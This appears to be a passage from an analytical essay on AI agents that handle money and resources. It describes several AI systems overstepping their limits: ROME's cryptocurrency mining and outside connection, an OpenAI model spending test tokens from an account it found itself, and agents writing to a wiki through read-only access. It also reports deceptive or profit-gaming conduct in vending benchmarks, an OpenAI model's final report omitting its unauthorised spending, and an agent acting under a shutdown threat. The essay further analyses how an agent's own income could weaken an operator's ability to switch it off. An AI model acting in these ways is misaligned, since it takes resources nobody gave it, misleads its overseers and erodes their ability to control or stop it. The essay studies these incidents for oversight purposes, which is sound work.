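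Most workers are more likely to face a customer who doesn't pay than a criminal charge. The JURIST commentary asks who the other party to the contract is when an agent posts a job and a person accepts it. That party must be somebody, perhaps the developer, the account owner or the site, but the site's description of agents that "hire" and "manage" people doesn't make clear who.

The commentary also discusses whether the worker might count as an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their routes, fares and use of the app. This January an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. An agent that specifies a job down to the minute and the camera angle leaves little to the worker's judgement, which strengthens the case for employment, though the case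 is weaker if the job is a single half-hour errand for a one-time customer. To claim the minimum wage, a worker would first have to find out whom to sue.

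## Agents put in charge of earning money

The $250 on GPT-4's debit card would have paid for about a dozen $20 jobs, after which the model would have needed more money from the researchers. An agent that trades can replace what it spends. Since 2025, several operators have given agents money and permission to do business with it. These cases show how well agents trade and what purchases they come up with, but not whether an agent would take money that nobody gave it.

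### The office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, which staff called Claudius, was told to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and selling them, and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

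Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over the messaging service Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff would restock the fridge for an hourly fee. Claudius learned of this service from its instructions, so it didn't have to come up with the idea of hiring people. The email tool couldn't actually reach anyone outside the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

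The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too. Claudius bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic staff 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If the shop bought an item for $8 and listed it at $10, staff would pay $7.50, and the shop would lose 50 cents on nearly every sale. When someone pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

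Results improved in the second phase. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Several things had changed at once, so it is hard to say which was responsible. The experimenters had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, added customer-tracking software, and shown the model what each item cost. Staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts. In addition, the experimenters made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

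Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. An overseer that runs on the same model as the agent it supervises may therefore miss that agent's mistakes.

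Claudius did once propose acting through a person on its own initiative. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea when another employee said it had no authority to hire. It also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Someone who happened to be reading the conversation stopped each plan. Purchases had a more reliable check, because the experimenters gave Claudius no way to pay and a person had to approve each one.

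The shop did worse with customers who had no stake in it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested the system in their newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts over $14,000 in sales, which it notes is not profit, across seven machines, six language models and more than 500 customers.

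### A simulated vending machine

The office shop grew out of a simulation described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). A language model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second program simulates the people or robots that would fill the machine. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which adds cash, money not yet collected from the machine and the purchase price of unsold stock.

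Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and beat the one human who tried the task, who spent five hours on it. But in its worst run it sold nothing. It tried to stock products that hadn't arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. The averages also overstate the models' earnings, because they include unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash.

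A later version, Vending-Bench 2, scores models only on their bank balance after a simulated year. The starting balance is still $500, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores for three models from early 2026, and TechFeed reports the record that Claude Opus 5 set in July.

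| Version | Player | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Original (net worth) | GPT-4o | $335 |
| Original | One human | $844 |
| Original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 |
| Version 2 (cash) | GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Version 2 | Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Version 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Version 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Version 2 | Strong human strategy, estimated | $63,000 |

The two versions have different rules, so scores can only be compared within the same version. Opus 5 reached about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could make, though no person has earned that amount.

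Some of the profit came from conduct that a real owner might have forbidden. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar, Opus 4.6 agreed but then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article connects this conduct with Opus 5's $11,182 record, but according to TechFeed, Opus 5 set that record playing alone. In a separate July contest between three models, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

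The contest, called Vending-Bench Arena, puts agents in the same location and lets them email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Nobody had suggested this to the model, but the experimenters had made profit the only measure of success. In at least one set of runs, they also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown in their instructions to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's published safety tests.

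Better behaviour doesn't always mean lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of its predecessors' deception and joined fewer price cartels, but earned less. GPT-5.5, however, made more money in the Arena than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, though it too took part in price-fixing. These results bear on premise 4 of the opening argument, since some models take profitable routes their operator would probably refuse, while others given the same task take fewer of them.

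The profit itself is weak evidence about real markets. In the original test, customers followed a formula and could not persuade the agent to give away a tungsten cube. GPT-4o chose the numbers that determined how they reacted to price, and it also wrote the suppliers' replies. Version 2 is harsher, but, as with the evolved circuits, a simulation contains only the effects its programmers put in. In a real market, a customer who doesn't get a refund can ask the bank to reverse the payment or warn other people, and price-fixing can lead to prosecution.

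A final balance is also a poor guide to how an agent would do in a different business. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, also points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. One agent might reach $8,000 by ordering carefully and another by not paying refunds, and only the first method would be likely to keep working with real people.

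### A real shop with staff and rent

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit.

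Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs' own blog, which says that the agent, Luna, needed employees, "so she posted job listings", and then interviewed candidates by phone. Luna hired two. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* adds that the agent found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished. A contractor built the furniture and shelves.

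This is better evidence than the CAPTCHA test that an agent can think of hiring people without being told to. In the 2023 test, the researchers wrote the hiring plan into the prompt, whereas Andon Labs says it let Luna run the shop. Still, hiring is an easy idea to come up with for a shop, since most descriptions of how to open one mention staff. The claim also comes from the company that ran the experiment.

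Andon Labs kept several controls. It is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, and Moneywise reports that its staff approve significant purchases. Staff also played a large part when the agent, Luna, first dismissed an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training but lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

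The employees contribute judgement as well as labour. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes several news reports, says Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store", he said. An employee who can see the room can protect the agent from its mistakes, which makes it harder to tell how well the agent would do with workers who simply obeyed.

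Even with this help, the shop has lost money. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and it once left the shop closed for three days because it had scheduled nobody to work. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop lost about $13,000 in the first month. By September the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales didn't cover the cost of running the AI model.

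Rent explains part of the shop's losses. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the rent at $7,500 a month. That is about $250 a day, half of what Luna estimates the shop needs to break even. Many people would struggle to run a gift shop profitably at that rent, so the losses don't prove that an agent couldn't earn money in a business with lower costs, such as writing software for customers online.

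### Cass and the nine o'clock deadline

Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (November 2026) describes an experiment with a smaller business and more pressure. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass on the open-source framework OpenClaw and gave it email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks.

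Cass designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop without anyone showing it how. The team then told Cass that if it made no sale by 9 a.m., they would switch it off and erase its memory. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI with a deadline, and pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London. It also sent many other messages and social media posts, but sold nothing.

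The experimenters supplied both the threat and the way to avoid it, so the agent didn't come up with the idea of earning money to survive. An agent that wanted only to sell a mug by nine would have sent much the same messages, apart from the appeal based on its own deletion. To tell whether the agent was trying to survive or only to make the sale, the team would have needed other runs, such as one with the same deadline but no threat, or one in which selling a mug didn't affect whether the agent kept running.

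Fry's team had earlier asked Cass to buy 50 paperclips, and it ran up more than $100 in AI usage while failing to get past websites' checks for bots. When they asked it to report a pothole, it wrote to a complaints address, then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed that letter with Fry's name. Cass had permission to use email, but nobody had asked it to write to the member of Parliament.

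Cass was also easy to trick into giving up its passwords. Fry joined a group chat under the name George, after the team had warned Cass not to share anything sensitive with George. She claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass gave her its usernames and passwords, then posted them on a public website. An agent like this may not keep its earnings for long, but whoever takes the money can use it in the same ways.

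### Why money matters more than any single tool

An operator can usually learn something about a tool's effects from its name. A calendar tool, for example, changes appointments. But an agent with $400 could buy a day of a painter's work, some rented computing power or an advertisement, and the operator can't tell which from the balance. Money therefore gives an agent access to what other people and firms sell, including tools the operator decided not to provide.

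An agent can also save the money it earns. If the operator removes its web browser, the agent can't make up for browsing it didn't do earlier, but it still has its earnings unless someone takes them away. It can spend them later, when its instructions, its abilities or the people watching it may have changed.

An agent can spend money on something unrelated to the work that earned it. For example, it can sell crisps for six months and then hire an investigator. An overseer who examined every sale would find nothing wrong and learn nothing about the investigator. The obvious remedy is to reserve the money for a specific purpose, but this is less effective once the agent has income.

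Suppose a vending agent takes $300 a month in sales and normally spends $200 of it on stock. Its operator gives it another $200 a month that it may spend only on stock. The agent buys the same stock with the new money and has all $300 of its sales money left for other things, instead of $100. The receipts for the reserved money are in order, but the effect is the same as an unrestricted gift. To prevent this, the operator has to control all of the agent's spending, including what it spends from its sales.

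Backlund and Petersson designed their test with this general usefulness in mind. They write that acquiring capital is necessary in many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI. They also acknowledge that developers might train models to score well on the test, which would strengthen the ability it was meant to monitor. Anthropic calls an agent that can reliably earn money a "dual-use technology" and says criminals could use one to finance themselves. It adds that, in the longer term, more capable AI systems may have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

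### When income exceeds running costs

Most agents depend on an operator who pays for their computing power and services, so the operator can stop them by ceasing to pay. Suppose an agent costs *c* dollars a month to run, earns *e* dollars a month, and has *b* dollars saved. If the operator stops contributing, the agent can keep going for

*b* / (*c* − *e*) months if *e* is less than *c*, and indefinitely if *e* is at least *c*.

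Take an agent that costs $900 a month and has saved $1,200.

| Monthly income | Shortfall without the operator | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $900 | 1.3 months |
| $300 | $600 | 2 months |
| $800 | $100 | 12 months |
| $1,000 | None | No limit; it saves $100 a month |

The first $300 of monthly income lets the agent run for less than a month longer, while going from $800 to $1,000 lets it run indefinitely. At $800 a month the agent still loses money but could last a year, so an operator who watches only whether it makes a profit may be late to notice that the threat to end its funding has become weak.

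Savings can also protect an agent from a bad market. Suppose the operator keeps paying $600 a month for six months after the agent's income reaches $1,000. The agent saves $700 a month and has $5,400 at the end. If the operator then stops paying and the agent's income falls to $600, the agent is short $300 a month, and its savings can cover that for a year and a half.

Switching off the computer or closing the bank account would still work on a profitable agent, but the operator must own or have access to the machine or account to do so. Ending the funding requires neither, so it would also stop a copy running somewhere the operator didn't know about, as long as that copy depended on the same funds. It wouldn't stop a copy that earned enough to cover its own costs, or one that took computing power without permission.

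Profit also changes the operator's incentives. Switching off the agent that earns $300 saves its operator $600 a month, while switching off the one that earns $1,000 costs the operator $100 a month, if the operator keeps the surplus. An operator with mild doubts about how the profitable agent gets its sales would have to give up income to switch it off.

Neither Cass nor Luna came close to this point, since Cass earned nothing and Luna's sales didn't cover its computing bill. Claudius had profitable weeks, but only with what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". More operators will soon be able to try, because in September 2026 Andon Labs offered a preview of Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. If one of those businesses earns enough to cover its costs, its owner will need a way to stop the agent other than no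 longer paying its bills.

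## Two agents that took computing power and funds nobody had given them

The office shop, the gift shop and the mug seller all traded with money their operators had given them. In two other cases, both from training runs, a model used resources its developers hadn't given it. An agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors that its developers, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, were using to train it. An OpenAI research model paid a fee from somebody else's account.

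### ROME and the firewall alerts

*Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025) describes ROME as a model for "agentic crafting", meaning work that takes many rounds of acting and checking, mostly programming. The agent reads a request, edits code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again. The team built ROME by training one of Alibaba's Qwen language models on more than a million records of agents at work.

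The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The model was given each task in a separate sandbox, with limits on what it could reach over the network, and ran commands until the episode ended. A program then scored the episode, for instance by checking whether the repaired code passed its tests, and training made the behaviour in high-scoring episodes more likely.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations came back at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the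 agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it.

The agent had also opened a connection to a computer outside the company. The team found this the most striking part because it could weaken their control over the system. The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the team to legal trouble.

The team says that the task prompts didn't ask for this behaviour, that the tasks didn't require it, and that it emerged as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The team could check the first two claims in its records. The third is an explanation, and the team reports no experiment that tests it.

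In the terms used here, the agent repurposed the processors, which the team had assigned to training, but took the outside connection, which nobody had given it. The difference matters for prevention because locking the processors would not have helped, since the training run needed them.

The team's account of the incident is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't give the number of episodes, the amount mined, where the coins went or what the model wrote before it began. Without the commands, it is also hard to rule out that the agent installed a mining program by accident. The training tasks drew on more than 20,000 code repositories, and software from strangers sometimes contains a hidden mining program. An agent that installed one while fixing a bug would produce mining traffic at exactly the times when it was running code. The team writes that the agent was "proactively" starting the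 relevant steps, which suggests they saw something more deliberate, but they could settle the question by publishing a few of the logs.

### Resource-seeking or a by-product of training

If the agent did choose to mine, people disagree about why. Some think it was seeking resources, an instrumental subgoal that Omohundro predicted, because coins or computing power would help with some other goal. Others think the mining served no goal, and training had just strengthened a habit of trying things with tools.

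The team's phrase "instrumental side effects" supports both readings, since "instrumental" implies a purpose and "side effect" implies there was none. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) takes the first reading and attributes it to the researchers. They supposedly said that ROME discovered ways of acquiring resources in pursuit of its training objective, but the team's own account is more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* leans towards the second, that reinforcement learning encouraged the agent to explore sequences of actions that brought reward.

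The resource-seeking interpretation doesn't explain when the agent could have used the coins. Coins don't help a program pass its tests, and each task ran in a separate sandbox. To use them later, the agent would have needed a way to find them again in another episode, and nothing in the team's account suggests it had one.

The by-product reading has a problem too, which shows up in the mathematics of training. ROME's training method is a refinement of REINFORCE, an algorithm that changes a model's parameters θ after each action in proportion to

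(*R* − *b*) × ∇_θ log π(*a* | *h*).

Here *R* is the episode's reward, *b* is a typical reward, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action *a* more likely after history *h*. If mining is unrelated to the reward, training on average pushes it down as much as up, so the habit should grow only by chance.

Mining cryptocurrency can become more common during training if it occurs alongside something useful. Suppose the agent mines in 10 of 100 episodes. If half the episodes succeed whether or not it mines, mining appears in 5 of the 50 successes, which is the same 10%. But suppose a willingness to try unusual commands leads to both mining and better debugging, so that 6 of the 10 mining episodes succeed, compared with 45 of the other 90. Mining now appears in 6 of 51 successes, or about 12%, so training would favour it slightly even though the coins didn't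 help the agent succeed.

A third possibility is that ROME picked up the idea before reinforcement learning began. Its earlier training data included code from about a million repositories, and people often use spare processors for mining. The team says the violations had no clear pattern over time. That fits occasional behavior learned earlier slightly better than behavior that rewards were steadily strengthening, but without counts it is weak evidence.

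Some evidence could separate a plan from a by-product:

| Evidence | If the agent wanted resources | If mining was a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote before mining | Names something the coins would pay for | Gives no use for them |
| Where the coins went | An account the agent could use later | Nowhere the agent could reach |
| Tests in which the agent already has ample money and computing power | Less mining | About as much mining |
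| Tests in which mining is impossible | The agent looks for another source | The agent gets on with the task |

The last two would be the most convincing, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its choices. They also don't need records from the original runs, so anyone who can reproduce the behaviour could do them.

The dispute is partly about two different questions, though, because "by-product of training" explains where a behaviour came from, while "resource-seeking" describes what the agent does. OpenAI found an example of how the two can go together when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during security tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended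 tools were missing or broken, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. Such rewards could train an agent to look for whatever it lacks.

### A fee on a test network

In the second case, on 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave a model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family a programming job during internal training. The model had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Putting a program on Sepolia requires a fee in test tokens, which the model did not have. The tokens have no market value, and some services give them away to developers.

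Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the instructions allowed the model to put new code on the network if it found nothing suitable there. But OpenAI wrote in its incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, that it had supplied no funds for the fee for doing so and had given no permission to spend from an account the model found by itself.

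The model first tried to get free tokens, which was the proper approach. When that failed, it checked 362 account addresses and found one it could use with enough tokens to cover the fee, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It then used that account to pay for the deployment. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that the model didn't move any tokens to another account. The owner remains unidentified, and OpenAI has withheld the amount.

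Before paying, the model considered whether using the funds was ethical. In reasoning Protos quotes, it noted that the funds "could be stolen anytime", called them "effectively abandoned" and the tokens "valueless", and concluded that spending them was "fine".

These are poor reasons. Anyone could take the funds, but that doesn't mean the owner had agreed to it. An unused balance may be abandoned, or it may belong to a developer who plans to run a test next week. The tokens had no price, but they were evidently useful to someone with a program to deploy, since the model could not finish without them. In the report that Engadget quotes, OpenAI concluded that a model can treat its own guess about the harm as if it were the owner's consent.

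The model's final report left out both the account and the spending. Engadget describes this as hiding the act, but there is little evidence that the model intended to hide it. It could have omitted them to conceal them or because the report covered only results, and none of the quoted reasoning is about what to put in the report. The evidence of intent is much clearer in another case that OpenAI has published. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and keep this from the user.

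Either way, an overseer who read only the final report would have learned that the code was running but not who had paid. OpenAI found the payment on 25 September, 91 days later, while reviewing earlier runs with wider monitoring.

### Why the model didn't just stop

The model could have finished the code and reported that it had no tokens for the fee, which would have been acceptable. A contractor who ran out of materials would normally do something similar, and OpenAI could have sent the tokens at almost no cost.

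How attractive that option becomes to a model depends on how training scores it. Suppose a finished job earns 1 point and an honest report of failure earns *s*. Suppose also that the scoring program has a chance *q* of noticing an unauthorised payment, in which case it gives 0. Taking the funds then earns 1 − *q* on average, so honesty pays better only if

*s* > 1 − *q*.

If the scorer notices one improper payment in ten, an honest report of failure has to earn more than 0.9 points, almost as much as success. Few people would design a test that way. Better detection lowers the threshold, and if the scorer notices eight in ten (*q* = 0.8), a score above 0.2 is enough.

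The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes the same point about the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that when a scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, "it pays out anyway", which makes such cheats more likely next time. The article also describes another OpenAI case from June, in which a model repeatedly questioned whether getting data from a government website without permission was ethical, and then went ahead. The automated grader marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect. With a grader that inconsistent, *q* is well below 1. This doesn't establish that earlier rewards caused the wallet incident, but it gives the by-product reading a plausible mechanism there too.

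OpenAI says it has since added safeguards against live internet access in tests like this one and extended its monitoring to all model traffic, with an alert to security staff if a model gets online. This should prevent a repeat, although tasks that use a live test network will then need either a private copy of the network or a supervised connection. Supplying the fee would have been simpler, but it would only have fixed a shortage that someone had anticipated. An instruction to stop and ask when something is missing would also cover unanticipated shortages, provided that training doesn't penalize the model for following it.

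### An ordinary task and a missing resource

The OpenAI wallet case is better evidence than ROME for the premise that a capable planner will use an indirect route when that helps it complete its task. ROME didn't need coins for its tasks. In the OpenAI case, the code had to run on the network, which required a fee in tokens, and the free tokens weren't available. Finding tokens therefore became a subgoal, and the model recorded its reasoning as it pursued it.

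OpenAI's model did this while working on a programming task with one thing missing, which often happens in real work. ARC Evals had told GPT-4 to hire a person, and Hannah Fry's team had told Cass that it would be erased if it sold nothing, but OpenAI's model received no such instruction or threat.

The case also complicates Thorstad's reply that agents may have values that keep them from misconduct. The agent did consider the owner's interests. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, an agent leaves a resource alone if it cares more about the consequences of taking it than about what it would gain. Here the agent estimated the harm at roughly zero, so finishing an ordinary job was enough reason to take the resource. Caring about harm offers little protection when the agent also estimates the harm and has a reason to estimate it low. If an agent were right about 95% of the accounts it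 judged abandoned, one owner in twenty would still lose funds they were using.

We don't know whether the same model would take real money. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* repeats a claim that someone would have lost real ether if this had happened on Ethereum's main network. But the model's justification relied on the tokens having no value, which would have been false on the main network. Without that justification, it might have stopped, or it might have produced another one. Running the same task on a closed network with tokens worth $1, $10 and $100 would be an inexpensive way to find out.

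Neither incident is evidence of a lasting aim to accumulate resources. The OpenAI model used the account to pay its fees and moved nothing else out of it, although an agent that wanted a reserve could have tried to keep some of the money. Mining accumulates coins, but the team doesn't report that ROME kept them, came back for them or spent them.

The AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026), in an interview about the Hugging Face incident, that cheating at an assigned task is a form of misalignment, but a less worrying one than pretending to pursue that task while secretly pursuing another. The wallet case looks like the first kind, since the model spent the tokens on the job OpenAI had set. ROME's mining served either some purpose other than its task or no purpose at all, and the published account doesn't show which.

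The incidents also came to light in different ways. Mining produces a lot of unusual traffic, which a firewall outside the sandbox could detect without any information about the agent. ROME's developers note that the first warning did not come from their training curves. A single small payment is much harder to notice on a network that carries many of them. In both cases, the evidence came from records that the agent had not written for its supervisors.

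### OpenAI's public list and the question of frequency

The wallet case is one of 19 that OpenAI had published by the middle of October 2026. OpenAI began the list on 16 September with six cases and a set of rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. A case can qualify without causing harm or belonging to a wider pattern, so a payment in worthless tokens could be included.

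Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and investigators then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline. The wallet case took 14 weekdays from discovery to publication on 15 October.

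According to Forlini, most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI widened its monitoring in September and reviewed old runs, so the dates partly reflect which runs it checked and don't show that models behaved worse in early summer.

OpenAI said its first six reports were individual instances and shouldn't be used as evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company added that the reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about and didn't reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers.

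Calculating a rate from the 19 cases would require knowing how many runs OpenAI examined, what share of the incidents its monitoring caught and what share of those it published. The true number of incidents would be 38 if it caught and published half of them, or 380 if it caught and published one in twenty. In ten thousand runs, 380 incidents would be a serious defect, but in a billion runs they would be very rare.

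Outsiders can't fill in these numbers. The testing organisation METR keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers several developers and relies mostly on public reports. METR warns that many reports contain very little information, and that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. The ROME team has published no count. A developer could supply a usable figure by checking every run in a random sample of training runs for unauthorised spending or use of computing power, and publishing the number of runs and the number of incidents.

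## Web access meant for reading that became a way to write

An agent that uses the web leaves traces on other people's computers, so outsiders can sometimes find an incident that its developer hasn't published. In late August 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents, whose web access was reportedly meant only for reading, had used the site as a message board while working on research tasks for OpenAI.

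### Four weeks in May and June

DseWiki was almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). tbreak (2026) reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. According to Business Today (2026), the site's moderator noticed spam on 2 June, and by mid-June the agents were making thousands of edits a week. The moderator deleted the pages one by one, and the agents created backup pages in response.

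On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site. The edits stopped the next day. Based on these dates, the editing lasted about four weeks, although several news reports give two months.

Von Arx, Byrd and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September, the day the Reuters story appeared. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and counted about 17,000 posts on DseWiki and another thousand elsewhere, made under more than 3,700 names. The number of agents is unknown because one agent can use several names. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026).

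### What OpenAI confirmed and what remains an inference

The researchers could see only the public traces, not OpenAI's instructions or the agents' private reasoning. About half the names suggested a link with OpenAI, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact is strong evidence alone, since anyone can invent a name and many other companies use the service. TechSpot described the attribution as unconfirmed, but OpenAI's statement settled the main point.

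| Claim | Evidence | OpenAI's public position in September |
|---|---|---|
| Its agents used wikis as message boards | Posts, names and network addresses | Confirmed |
| The agents were allowed to read but not post | The researchers' reading of the posts | No public explanation |
| Staff found the activity in June and stopped it | Visits from OpenAI's network just before the edits ended | Has not said when it learned |
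| Some agents tried to hack the site | A security researcher's reading of attempts to tamper with it | Disputed |
| OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigation | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | Denied |

The second row matters most for containment. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the researchers as saying that the agents found a way to write through their read access. The posts are consistent with this claim, but OpenAI could settle whether it is correct by publishing the task instructions. If the instructions didn't mention posting, the agents broke no explicit rule by writing on the wiki, though they were still sharing answers to a test.

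The timing makes the June inference plausible, but it isn't enough to establish who at OpenAI knew. Reuters' sources said officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before September, while the first visit from OpenAI's network came 75 days before the story. Both could be true if a few employees found the posts in June and senior staff heard later. The activity may also have continued after the edits on DseWiki stopped. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 more sites that agents had used between May and July, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

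Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, a research matter, but its agents' July breach of Hugging Face as a security incident. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived.

### A request is also a message

To read a web page, a program sends a request to a computer that belongs to somebody else. Software on that computer usually sends back the page and changes nothing except its own records, but it can also take other actions in response to the request. For example, just opening the unsubscribe link in some newsletters removes the reader from the mailing list. A program that opened every link in an inbox to read the pages could therefore cancel subscriptions without having a tool for cancelling them.

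"Read-only" therefore describes what the designer expects a request to do. The operator can control what the agent sends, but the effect also depends on how the receiving computer responds. The designers built the agents' web tool as an actuator but apparently hadn't listed one of its channels, much as the laboratory PCs were unlisted transmitters for the evolved circuit.

If the researchers are right about the task, OpenAI granted web access for reading and the agents used it to post. The wiki accepted edits from the public, so an agent could post there without breaking in. Reuters describes the behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. The disputed attempts to tamper with DseWiki are different, because permission to edit pages doesn't include permission to interfere with the site itself.

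### Limits on tools and limits on effects

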